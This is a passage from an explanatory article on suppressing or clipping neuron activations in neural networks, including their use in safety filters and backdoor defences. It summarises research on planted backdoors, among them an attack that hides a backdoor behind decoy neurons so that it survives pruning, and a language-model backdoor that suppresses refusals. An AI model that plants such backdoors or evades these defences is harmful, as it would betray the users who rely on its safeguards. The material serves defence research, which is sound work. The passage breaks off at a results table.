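# Filtering neuron outputs inside neural networks: suppressing or removing activations before they take effect

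## Where a neuron's output can be intercepted and what can be done to it

Filtering neuron outputs changes what a neural network does while it runs. A neural network is a long calculation in stages, where the results of one stage are the inputs of the next. Anyone who runs the calculation on their own machines can stop it between two stages, look at the intermediate numbers and overwrite some of them before it continues. If a few of those numbers lead a language model to give instructions for making a poison, overwriting them might prevent that without affecting the model's other abilities. Researchers also disable parts of a network this way to find out what those parts do. A safety filter uses the same technique but keeps the intervention in place while the model is in use.

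### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

A neuron in a neural network is a formula that multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed activation function. The result is the neuron's output, also called its activation. Training sets the weights, which do not change after that. A simple and common activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, a ReLU neuron with weights 1 and −3 outputs 2 on the inputs 5 and 1, where the sum is 2, and 0 on the inputs 1 and 1, where the sum is −2.

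A layer is a set of neurons that all take the same inputs, each with its own weights, and outputs a list of activations, one per neuron. Without the activation function, a stack of layers would be no more powerful than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each token. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe this vector as a residual stream, a running state to which every layer adds its output. Each block of the transformer makes two additions. An attention layer brings in information from earlier tokens. Then an MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"; many papers write "feed-forward network")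 works on each token's vector separately:

x_mid = x + Attention(x, earlier tokens)

x_new = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

After the last block, one more matrix turns the state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token. Attention and MLP layers only add to the stream, so whatever one layer contributes stays there for all later layers to use (*From Detection to Refusal*, 2026). A later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite, which is a good reason to intercept a contribution before it enters the stream.

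The MLP layer holds the neurons. In its original form, it expands the vector into a longer list of sums, applies ReLU to each and projects the result back down to the original length. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) replaced the first half of the layer with a product of two terms, one of which gates the other. His original model had vectors of 768 numbers and 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. The gated model had 2,048 neurons per layer, to keep the number of weights equal, and still did better at filling in missing text (a log-perplexity of 1.636 against 1.677, where lower is better). Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement. By 2024, his SwiGLU variant was the most widely used GLU variant in recent large language models, according to *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024).

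With x for the stream at one token (after a rescaling step, normalisation), the gated layer is:

MLP(x) = W_down ( φ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x )

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and φ is Swish, φ(t) = t / (1 + e⁻ᵗ), a smooth relative of ReLU. Everything about filtering follows from the way this formula splits up. As *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) sets it out, neuron i consists of three weight vectors: row i of W_gate, row i of W_up and column i of W_down. Write gᵢ, uᵢ and wᵢ for them. Multiplying a matrix by a list of numbers gives the sum of the matrix's columns, each weighted by the matching number, so:

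aᵢ = φ(gᵢ · x) (uᵢ · x)

MLP(x) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

The number aᵢ is the neuron's activation, and wᵢ is its write vector. The write vector is the same for every input, so the text determines only how much of it the neuron adds to the stream.

In a gated layer, a neuron's activation can be negative because uᵢ · x can be, so an extreme value may lie on either side of zero. Activations are also rarely exactly zero. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) counts a gate as closed when gᵢ · x is zero or less, but Swish returns about −0.27 at −1, so a neuron with a closed gate still adds a little to the layer's output. Many neurons are near the bottom of their range most of the time. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) reports that in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the median neuron in a sample of 400 had a positive activation at only 7.6% of token positions,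 against 48% in a network with random weights. Setting such a neuron's activation to zero changes very little on most text.

### Before the projection, not after it

The place to intercept a neuron is after the nonlinearity and before the down projection, where its activation is still a separate number. A toy layer shows why. It has three neurons and a residual stream of only two numbers. On some input the activations are (0.2, 3.0, 1.0), and the write vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The layer's output is

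0.2 · (1, 0) + 3.0 · (0, 1) + 1.0 · (1, 1) = (1.2, 4.0).

Suppose neuron 2 is the harmful one. Before the projection, replacing its activation of 3.0 with 0 removes its contribution and changes the output to (1.2, 1.0). After the projection, the second coordinate of the output is 4.0, of which 3.0 came from neuron 2 and 1.0 from neuron 3. Zeroing that coordinate gives (1.2, 0), which removes neuron 3's contribution too. Subtracting 3.0 · (0, 1) would remove only neuron 2's contribution, but this requires having saved the activation. It can't be recovered from the output, since activations of (1.2, 4.0, 0) would also have produced (1.2, 4.0).

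Activation functions also give a reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful. Ferrando and colleagues explain this by starting with a network that has no activation function, f(x) = xW₁W₂. If the intermediate result xW₁ is rotated by any rotation O and the next matrix undoes the rotation, the output stays the same: xW₁OO⁻¹W₂ = xW₁W₂. No set of axes is therefore special, and a property is as likely to lie across many coordinates as along one. An activation function that acts on each number separately breaks this symmetry. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), but if (1, −1) is rotated 45 degrees anticlockwise before ReLU and rotated back afterwards, it comes out unchanged. The choice of axes now affects the output, so the network has what is called a privileged basis. This makes a single neuron more likely to mean something by itself but doesn't guarantee it, since some neurons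 are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things.

The residual stream has no such nonlinearity acting on its coordinates. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested whether a model's performance depends on the choice of axes. They used a model whose normalisation step they had altered to treat all axes alike, and multiplied every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream by a random rotation or its inverse. The loss, about 3.02 nats, hardly changed. In theory, then, coordinate 17 of the stream is no more likely to be meaningful than any random mixture of coordinates.

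In practice, some coordinates of the stream do stand out. In their 200-million-parameter model, Elhage and colleagues found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer reached values beyond 6, far into the tails. After ruling out other causes, they suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update of each weight separately. A follow-up, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this suspicion with models trained with plain gradient descent (SGD) instead of Adam, which lacked the effect. The extreme values therefore seem to be a by-product of training, and they reveal little about what a coordinate represents.

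The point of interception can make a large difference in a real model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that would keep Llama 3.1 8B choosing the right verb form ("The parents are", not "is") while every other unit was held at its average. The sets were about 100 times smaller when the units were activations before the down projection than when they were coordinates of the MLP layer's output. This gap is important for anyone who hopes to change one function and leave the rest alone, although verb agreement is a narrow test. The researchers hypothesize that the privileged basis explains the gap, but they did not prove it.

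### What to put in place of the activation

Here, a is a neuron's activation on the current input, and a′ is the value that the down projection receives instead. In the toy layer, we assume that neuron 2's activation is 3.0 on one in six of the ordinary inputs in a reference set and 0 on the rest, so its mean is 0.5.

| Operation | Rule | Neuron 2 | Layer's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | a′ = a | 3.0 | (1.2, 4.0) |
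| Zero ablation | a′ = 0 | 0 | (1.2, 1.0) |
| Mean ablation | a′ = average of a over the reference set | 0.5 | (1.2, 1.5) |
| Resample ablation | a′ = the activation on another input, drawn at random | 0, or 3.0 one time in six | (1.2, 1.0) or (1.2, 4.0) |
| Scaling by α = 0.5 | a′ = αa | 1.5 | (1.2, 2.5) |
| Clamping at c = 5 | a′ = c | 5.0 | (1.2, 6.0) |
| Clipping to the range from 0 to 1 | a′ = min(max(a, 0), 1) | 1.0 | (1.2, 2.0) |

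The first coordinate doesn't change because neuron 2's write vector is (0, 1). In general, changing a neuron's activation from a to a′ changes the layer's output by (a′ − a)w, where w is the neuron's write vector. Every operation on a given neuron therefore shifts the stream along the same line, and operations differ only in how far they shift it and on which inputs.

Ablation has a stricter meaning than reducing a neuron's output. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines a total ablation as one whose replacement value is statistically independent of the current input. Zero, mean and resample ablation all meet this definition. So does clamping a neuron at a constant, although people often clamp it at a high value to see what it does. Scaling does not, because halving activations of 3.0 and 2.0 gives 1.5 and 1.0, and later layers can still use the difference. Clipping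 does not either, because it leaves values within its range unchanged, which is useful when ordinary variation is harmless and only extreme values are a concern.

A neuron's output can be replaced with zero or with its mean over a reference set. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls the mean slightly more principled, because zero has no special status. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across the reference set and preserve what is constant across it. A safety filter that uses mean ablation therefore has to take the average from harmless text. If neuron 2 outputs 3.0 on every harmful prompt and the average is taken over those prompts only, the filter replaces 3.0 with 3.0 and does nothing.

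Mean ablation sets neuron 2 to 0.5, a value it never takes on any input, whereas resample ablation always uses a value it does take. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes mean ablation as inserting the average activation and resample ablation as averaging the effects of many different insertions. Directly after the projection, the two methods give the same average output. Resampling produces (1.2, 1.0) five times in six and (1.2, 4.0) once, which average to the mean-ablation output of (1.2, 1.5). The results differ in the later layers because those layers are nonlinear.

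Li and Janson add a further option, optimal ablation. It replaces the activation with the constant a* that keeps the model's outputs as close as possible to the original ones:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[ L( M(X, a), M(X) ) ]

Here M(X) is the normal output on input X, M(X, a) is the output with the unit held at a, L measures the difference, and E is the average over inputs. The best constant, a*, has no closed formula, so the search starts from the mean and improves it by gradient descent. The argument for using a* is that a bad replacement deletes information and may also "spoof" the later layers by inserting a value that normally goes with a different input. Using a* removes as much of the spoofing as a constant can. The method is meant for measurement, but someone building a filter could also compute a* over harmless text, since the choice of replacement affects how much of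 the network's other behavior breaks.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, have a neat way of seeing what a given replacement amounts to. They take pairs of statements, one true and one false, that are otherwise alike. Let m be the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two, and let Δ be the activation on the partner statement minus the activation on the current one. A replacement value v then corresponds to a dose

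λ = 2(m − v) / Δ,

where +1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron the value that belongs to the partner. Suppose the toy neuron stands at 3.0 on a true statement and at 1.0 on its false partner. Then m = 2, Δ = −2, and zero ablation works out at λ = −2. It does not blank out the signal. It drives the neuron past its value for a false statement and out the other side. Only v = 2 would have removed the signal, and that number differs from one pair to the next.

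### The detector and the operation

A filter has a detector, which judges, and an operation, which changes. If d is the detector's verdict (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and T is any of the operations above, the filter is

a′ = T(a) if d = 1, and a′ = a if d = 0.

The simplest filters run on every input without checking anything first. Someone has decided in advance that neuron 2 is harmful, so d always equals 1. With clipping, the detector is a comparison between the activation and a bound, so one formula covers both the detector and the operation. A fully conditional filter has a separate detector, often a probe, which is a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations. The detector can read one part of the network while the operation changes another, as long as the detector's inputs are computed before the operation runs. For the same token, a probe at layer 10 can trigger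 a change at layer 20, but not the other way round.

It helps to distinguish the probe from the operation because they fail in different ways. The probe may miss an unusually worded question about poisons, so the operation never runs. Or the probe may be right every time, but the operation suppresses a neuron that has little to do with poisons.

If the detector always returns 1 and the operation is zero ablation, the filter has the same effect as deleting the neuron. The term aᵢwᵢ drops out of the sum on every input, as it would if someone removed the neuron's row from W_gate, its row from W_up and its column from W_down. Deleting neurons to make a network smaller is called pruning. Some of the other operations also have permanent equivalents. Halving neuron 2 on every input is the same as changing its write vector from (0, 1) to (0, 0.5). Holding it at its mean of 0.5 is the same as deleting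 it and adding the constant (0, 0.5) to the layer's output. Clipping it on every input changes its activation function, so no change to the neuron's weights alone will reproduce it.

A conditional filter has no such equivalent. Suppose a chemistry student's question and a poisoner's question both produce the activations (0.2, 3.0, 1.0), and a detector elsewhere in the network flags only the poisoner's. The layer must then output (1.2, 4.0) for the student and (1.2, 1.0) for the poisoner. Because the write vectors are fixed, equal activations produce equal outputs, so no deletion or rescaling can produce both results. One could build the detector into the network, but that would add parts rather than remove a neuron.

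This matters a good deal once a model leaves its developer's servers. A deletion is part of every copy of the weights, but a conditional filter has to be run separately, so anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out. The filter's advantage is that the student can still use neuron 2.

### Running the operation during a forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. Software libraries let programmers insert their own code into it through hooks, which are functions that the library calls at a chosen point. In PyTorch, a widely used library, every layer or group of layers is a "module". According to *PyTorch hooks Part 2*, a post on the library's developer forum, when a program calls a module, PyTorch first runs any pre-forward hooks, which may change the module's inputs. It then performs the module's own calculation and runs any forward hooks, which may change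 the output.

The natural choice for a neuron filter is a pre-forward hook on the down projection, because that module's input is the list of activations. The hook receives the list, runs the detector if there is one, overwrites the necessary entries and returns the list. A forward hook on the same module runs too late, after the activations have been mixed into a sum. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, a forward hook can also overwrite the module's input, but this doesn't affect the forward pass because the module has already used it. Registering a hook returns a handle, and calling `handle.remove()` removes the filter.

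A language model generates one token at a time, and the hook runs at each step. Its effects accumulate because the altered stream goes on to the later layers, attention carries parts of it to later tokens, and any token that comes out differently becomes part of the input for the next step.

A text filter reads the model's finished output and either passes it on or blocks it. It needs no access to the weights and no theory of what any neuron does, but it has only the words to work with. A hook can change the answer itself. Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions of the type "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and scaled one neuron in layer 23 by factors from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25. In a majority of cases, they could flip the model's top answer from the capital to the state. A text filter could only have passed or blocked "Austin". However, using a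 hook this way requires knowing which neuron to scale.

Researchers disagree about what a filter should act on. Some would clip any activation that leaves its normal range, without claiming to know what the neuron does. Others identify individual neurons linked to a harmful function and suppress them. Because unrelated functions may share a neuron, many methods instead suppress directions in activation space, or features extracted from the activations by a second network called a sparse autoencoder. Another approach is to train the network so that the harmful function ends up in a part that developers can remove. Other researchers would leave the activations unchanged, use them at most as a warning sign, and block harmful answers before they reach the user.

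## Clipping unusual values without knowing what the neurons mean

The filter clips each neuron's activation to the range between the lowest and highest values it reached on ordinary, trusted data. This method assumes that problems produce unusual activations. Researchers have tested that assumption on faulty hardware, images unlike the training data, and networks that an attacker has tampered with, and it holds up best for faulty hardware.

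### Faulty hardware

A stray particle can flip a bit in a chip during a calculation. Flipping a low-order bit hardly changes a number, but flipping a high-order one can turn 2 into 1,026. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, point out that many operations in a network are monotone, meaning that a larger input error produces a larger output error. A fault that ruins the answer has therefore usually caused a large error where it struck. Clipping shrinks that error, and networks tolerate small errors well.

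The tool Ranger takes its bounds from the largest values observed on a random 20% of the training data. It clips at every activation function and at the pooling and reshaping steps that follow one. Suppose the first ReLU has a bound of 10 and the next a bound of 1,000, and a fault in the pooling step between them turns 2 into 1,026. If Ranger clipped only at the ReLUs, the second would reduce the faulty value only to 1,000. Applying the first ReLU's bound to the pooling step reduces it to 10.

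The researchers flipped one random bit per run, with 3,000 to 5,000 runs for each of eight networks. Clipping reduced the share of faults that changed the answer from 14.92% to 0.44% in the six image classifiers, and from 24.98% to 0.49% in Comma.ai's steering network. Nvidia's steering network, Dave, improved less, from 20.42% to 7.35%, because its last step is an arctangent that magnifies small errors. None of the networks lost accuracy. In VGG16, one of the image classifiers, values exceeded the bounds in only 5 of 50,000 fault-free cases.

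Clipping works so well here because faults rarely matter unless they produce large values. The last layer is an exception. Chen and colleagues left it out of the fault tests because its values feed directly into the answer, and clipping them did not help. The last layer also seems to be especially vulnerable in language models. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026), the output layer of Qwen3-0.6B had a vulnerability score above 0.18, compared with roughly 0.03 to 0.06 for attention and MLP layers.

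Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FT2*, adapted range restriction to text generation and protected only the layers they considered critical. Across seven language models, silent corruptions (wrong results with no error message) fell by 92.92%, while running time rose by 3.42%. *BitFlipScope* (2025) describes an alternative to clipping that locates the damaged block of a language model and reduces its contribution. This recovered over 80% of the lost performance without retraining. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) notes that a bit flip can produce infinity or NaN ("not a number"). Clipping brings infinity back to the bound, but NaN needs separate handling because it is neither above nor below any bound.

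### Unfamiliar images

A classifier trained to recognize 1,000 kinds of object will pick one of them for any image, often with great confidence, even if the image shows none of them. A common safeguard computes a score from the network's outputs and rejects the image if the score is low. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) found that in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier, familiar images produced fairly even average activations across neurons, while unfamiliar images produced sharp peaks in some neurons. These peaks raised the score. ReAct caps every activation in that layer at a single value c, then computes the score.

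The table shows results for different caps, averaged over four sets of unfamiliar images. The third column is the share of unfamiliar images that pass when the threshold admits 95% of familiar ones.

| Cap, as a percentile of familiar activations | c | Unfamiliar images that pass | Accuracy on familiar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | none | 58.41% | 75.08% |
| 99th | 2.25 | 44.57% | 75.12% |
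| 90th | 1.00 | 31.43% | 73.75% |
| 80th | 0.72 | 41.51% | 71.93% |
| 65th | 0.50 | 74.62% | 67.14% |

The best cap, at the 90th percentile, also raised the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.93. This cap cuts well into the normal range, clipping 10% of the activations on familiar images, but it works because it reduces the activations on unfamiliar images more. The small loss of accuracy can be avoided by using the clipped network only to compute the score and the original network to classify the image, so ReAct works more as a detector than as a filter.

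Later tests of the method gave mixed results. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports its best results when combining its own detector with ReAct. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) found that capping at the 90th percentile worsened the average result for all nine scores on two convolutional networks, although it helped in some individual comparisons. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) tested the method on classifiers of brain signals and found a significant gain for only one model on one dataset. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that the truncation itself is harmful and that rescaling alone detects better.

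Differences in architecture may also keep such a rule from working in language models. *CORE* (2026) reports that ASH, a relative of ReAct that zeroes low activations, falls to near chance on a vision transformer. ASH relies on the many zeros that ReLU produces, which the transformer's features lack.

### Planted triggers

An attacker who controls a network's training can plant a backdoor, so that the network behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) built on an earlier observation that triggers activate neurons that are inactive on clean inputs. Such a neuron normally outputs only zero, so deleting it is the same as clipping it to its normal range. They ranked the neurons of one late layer by average activation on clean data and deleted them one by one, starting with the least active, until accuracy had dropped by more than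 4%. This reduced the success rates of three attacks: from 99% to 0% for sunglasses that made a face recogniser misidentify the wearer as a chosen person, from 77% to 13% for a noise pattern that fooled a speech recogniser, and from 98% to 35% for a sticky note on traffic signs.

They then designed an attack that evades their own pruning defence. The attacker deletes the silent neurons, trains the backdoor into the remaining ones and puts the silent neurons back as decoys, which the defender then prunes instead of the backdoor. In the face network, the backdoor now survived pruning until accuracy on clean images was below 23%. To counter this, they followed the pruning with a short round of retraining on clean data, which changes the backdoor because the backdoor now shares neurons with normal behaviour. This combination cut the new attack's success rate to 0% for faces and speech and 37%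 for traffic signs. However, much of that reduction came from the retraining, which is not a form of filtering.

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, look for sensitive neurons instead of silent ones. They multiply each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias (a constant added to its sum) by 1 + ξ, with δ and ξ between −0.4 and 0.4, and choose the changes that do most damage on clean images. A backdoored network then tends to output the attacker's target label even though no trigger is present. To decide which neurons to delete, they give each one a mask m between 0 and 1 and minimise

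α · L(m) + (1 − α) · max L(m, δ, ξ)

L is the error on clean images, the maximum runs over the allowed changes, and α is 0.2. The method removes every neuron whose mask ends up below 0.2. On ResNet-18 with 500 clean images, the success rate of six attacks fell by an average of 96.44 percentage points, and accuracy fell by 1.47 points. The results can be sensitive to the number of search steps. Against one attack, a single step left a success rate of 0.46%, but ten steps marked more neurons as suspicious and left 31.34%.

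In *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023) keep all the neurons and learn an upper bound for each one's activation. They choose bounds that barely change the class scores on clean images but limit how far the highest score can exceed the second highest, because backdoors produce extreme confidence. Clipping reduced the success rate of a backdoor triggered by a small image patch from 99.41% to 2.21%. A backdoor triggered by a faint chessboard pattern across the whole image still worked 26.19% of the time on average, with wide variation between networks, because its activations were barely larger than normal. On a network without a backdoor, clipping lowered accuracy by about four points.

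Clipping again worked better as a detector. When Wang and colleagues compared the clipped network with the original and treated a large change in confidence as a sign of a trigger, the chessboard's success rate fell to 0.45%. They also tested an attacker who trained the network to get around the clipping bounds. With the heaviest penalty on large activations, the attack got past the clipping 53.08% of the time, but the network's ordinary accuracy fell to 77.77%, low enough to make a buyer suspicious. Comparing the two networks reduced this attack's success rate to 2.28%.

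The two later papers report very different results for Fine-Pruning against a patch trigger, though they used the same type of network and dataset. After Fine-Pruning, the attack still succeeded 5.34% of the time in Wu and Wang's test and 86.49% of the time in Wang and colleagues' test. The results probably differ because Wang and colleagues seem to have skipped the retraining, since they describe the version they tested as leaving the network's parameters unchanged.

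Pruning has a weaker record against backdoors in language models. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) argues that the older pruning methods are hard to transfer because a language model's backdoor can lead to any text, while a classifier's leads to one of a fixed set of labels. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested five kinds of pruning. Removing whole attention heads or MLP layers weakened a backdoor that suppresses refusals faster than it weakened the model's general abilities. A backdoor that changes the sentiment of the output persisted and sometimes grew stronger as the model got worse. Silent neurons are also hard to define, since activations in gated layers are rarely exactly zero. Fine-Pruning and Adversarial Neuron Pruning are still used as baselines. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applies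 both, but only to the adapter, a small trainable add-on. To save computation on an 8-billion-parameter model, it had to cut the number of clean samples for Adversarial Neuron Pruning from 500 to 128.

### Huge values that language models need

Language models also have a few enormous activations that are normal. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines an activation as "massive" if its magnitude is above 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. For a short sentence, at most four of the roughly 40,000 values in the residual stream were massive. They were always on the same two coordinates, at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

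Setting these four values to zero at the layer where they first appear reduced average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%, and perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, became infinite. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values had no effect. Replacing the massive values with their averages left accuracy at 68.94%, so the model depends on their size but not on any information in them, and they act as constants that draw attention to their tokens.

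Whether clipping breaks such a model therefore depends on the bounds. Ranger's rule, which sets the bound at the largest value seen on clean data, would leave the massive activations alone. In LLaMA2-7B only a tenth of the values exceed 0.6 in size, so a single cap at the 90th percentile would cut an activation of 2,622 to 0.6. Sun and colleagues did not test clipping, but this is close to setting the value to zero. Separate bounds for each coordinate avoid the collapse but can miss faults. A coordinate that normally reaches 2,600 at the first token gets a bound of at least 2,600 at every token, so a fault that writes 2,000 to that coordinate on an ordinary word would not be clipped.

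These measurements come from the residual stream, but filtering neurons raises the same problem. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) traced the massive values in LLaMA3.2-3B to the second layer's MLP, where the product of the two gated terms is already massive before the down projection. According to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), a single input channel of one such layer triggers these values. A carelessly chosen bound on that channel could presumably keep them from forming.

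Normal large values can also make faults worse. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) traced the worst effects of random bit flips in the weights of OPT-125M, a small language model, to weights that multiply one channel. That channel's activation is about 6, while those around it stay within 0.2 of zero. The error in the output is the activation times the error in the weight, so it is about thirty times larger than it would be with an activation of 0.2. Developers may be able to avoid the conflict during training, since Sun and colleagues found that models trained with explicit constants in their attention layers do not develop massive activations.

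### Harmful text from normal activations

A model can write a recipe for poison without any neuron taking an unusual value. It learned to do so from ordinary training text, probably using neurons that also respond to chemistry homework and safety data sheets, which are common in any reasonable set of clean data. The attack with decoy neurons is experimental evidence of this, since Liu and colleagues deliberately trained harmful and normal behavior into the same neurons. They add that a backdoor could also work by suppressing neurons that are normally active. Clipping would miss that too, because zero is within the normal range of most ReLU neurons.

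Clipping each neuron to its own range also misses unusual combinations. If two neurons each reach 3 on clean text but never exceed 1 at the same time, the pair (3, 3) still passes the filter. A cap along a direction, such as the sum of the two, would catch it.

Clipping is just as likely to make the opposite error and alter activations on input that is unusual but harmless. The unfamiliar images in the ReAct tests were harmless pictures of scenes, textures and wildlife. Bounds recorded on English prose would probably clip activations on a Tamil poem or a page of assembly code more readily than those on a politely worded question about nerve agents. Catching that question requires comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests, and the filter then depends on a judgement about what the neurons do.

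## Suppressing neurons that have been matched to a harmful function

The neuron is the simplest unit for comparing activations on harmful and harmless text. Supporters of using neurons argue that they are the network's own parts. The main alternative, a sparse autoencoder, is a second network that someone has to train and keep in memory. It only approximates the activations it rewrites, which leaves an error that nobody can interpret. Arora and colleagues consider the benefits of such learned units unclear and think it prudent to exhaust what neurons can offer before relying on them. Critics reply that many neurons are polysemantic, so suppressing one may disrupt several unrelated functions.

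### Finding out what a neuron does

The most direct way to match a neuron to a function is to run the network on a large collection of text and read the passages on which the neuron's activation was highest. If the top twenty all contain insults, the neuron is probably related to insults. But these passages come from one extreme of the neuron's range. It might also respond moderately to thousands of surgery reports, none of which would make the top twenty. The passages also show only what raises the activation. The neuron's effect on the model's answer depends on its write vector and on the layers after it.

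A language model can interpret the neurons instead. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Arora and colleagues used neuron descriptions that Choi and colleagues had produced in 2024. Choi and colleagues had a language model write 20 candidate descriptions of each neuron and a second model predict the neuron's activations from each candidate, then kept the description that gave the best predictions. This removes vague or wrong descriptions if at least one of the 20 is right. But even a description that predicts the activations perfectly does not show how the neuron affects the output.

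Researchers looking for a known function can score each neuron as a classifier. They take sentences labelled toxic or harmless, record the neuron's highest value on each and compute the AUROC, which is the probability that a random toxic sentence gets a higher value than a random harmless one. If a neuron reaches 5 and 3 on two toxic sentences and 4 and 1 on two harmless ones, the toxic value is higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. This score uses the whole labelled set instead of a few extreme passages, but it still measures only correlation. A neuron that tracks sentence length would score well if the toxic sentences happened to be longer. A neuron that responds to insults might even help the model answer them politely.

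Gradient attribution instead estimates each neuron's effect on the output. The gradient is the rate at which a chosen output, such as the score of one answer, changes as the neuron's activation changes. The gradient at a single activation can be misleading. Suppose an answer's score rises one-for-one with the activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. At an activation of 3 the gradient is zero, so the neuron looks irrelevant, although setting it to 0 would lower the score by 1. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over the path from 0 to 3, which gives 1/3, and multiplies that by the distance of 3 to get the correct effect of 1. In practice, programs use a few steps along the path and score many neurons at once, so they only estimate what removing each one would do. They also need a single number to measure, which is easier to define for a multiple-choice answer than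 for a page of dangerous advice.

Ablation tests a neuron's effect directly by replacing its activation and observing whether the behavior changes. This is slow for a whole model. Mistral-7B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, so testing each neuron separately on one prompt would take 458,752 runs. A score that is faster to compute can produce a shortlist of neurons to ablate, with random neurons ablated for comparison. The results may still understate a neuron's effect if later layers compensate for the loss, or overstate it if the replacement value itself changes the behavior.

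Researchers combined matching and ablation in image generators before they did so in current language models. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) studied networks that turn random numbers into pictures. Each unit's activations form a grid laid out like the picture. The researchers compared these grids with the output of a program that labels which pixels show trees, windows and other objects, then switched off the units that matched one kind of object. When they switched off the tree units, trees disappeared from pictures of churches and the generator filled in the building behind them. Tables and chairs in conference rooms were harder to remove. Switching off units that produced visible flaws made the pictures look more realistic. Removing unwanted output in this way is close to what a safety filter should do, but harmful advice is much harder to recognize and count than trees.

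### AURA: scaling neurons by how well they detect toxic text

Suau and others (2022) matched neurons in language models to concepts. Fixing these "expert" neurons at the values they take when a concept is present made the model write about that concept, but setting them to zero did not reliably stop the model from doing so. *Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) addressed this problem with a gentler method called AURA (AUROC adaptation).

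AURA scores neurons on 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments from Jigsaw, a labelled collection of Wikipedia comments. If a is a neuron's AUROC, AURA multiplies its value by

1 − 2(a − 0.5) = 2(1 − a) if a is above 0.5, and by 1 otherwise.

| AUROC a | Multiplier | A value of 3.0 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The method multiplies each neuron's output by a number that ranges from 1, for neurons that separate toxic from harmless text no better than chance, to 0, for neurons that separate them perfectly. In the tested models, the lowest multipliers were roughly 0.2 to 0.3, which corresponds to an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.9, so no neuron was switched off completely. Developers don't have to choose how many neurons to suppress or how strongly. Because the multipliers never change, developers can build them into the weights permanently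 and don't need a hook.

AURA scores and scales each neuron's weighted sum before the nonlinearity. With ReLU this is equivalent to scaling the activation, since a fifth of the sum gives a fifth of the output. A gated neuron has two sums, g · x and u · x, which AURA scores and scales separately. If both equal 5 and both get a multiplier of 0.2, they become 1 and 1, and the neuron's activation falls from about 24.8 to 0.73, which is 3% of its original value. AURA also scales the outputs of the down projection, which make up an eighth of the values it scores in Mistral-7B. Each of these outputs mixes all the neurons in a layer, so part of AURA's effect does not come from scaling single neurons.

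To measure toxicity, Suau and colleagues gave each model 5,000 sentence openings and generated 25 continuations of each. The toxicity columns below show the percentage of openings for which a classifier judged at least one continuation toxic. The perplexity columns are for Wikipedia text, and lower is better. The researchers tried setting different numbers of the top-scoring neurons to zero, and the zeroing columns show the best result that raised perplexity by less than 2.

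| Model | Toxicity, original | Toxicity, AURA | Toxicity, zeroing | Perplexity, original | Perplexity, AURA | Perplexity, zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 38.2 | 28.9 | 34.8 | 29.07 | 28.11 | 28.90 |
| Falcon-7B | 38.2 | 18.0 | 34.6 | 9.00 | 9.52 | 8.99 |
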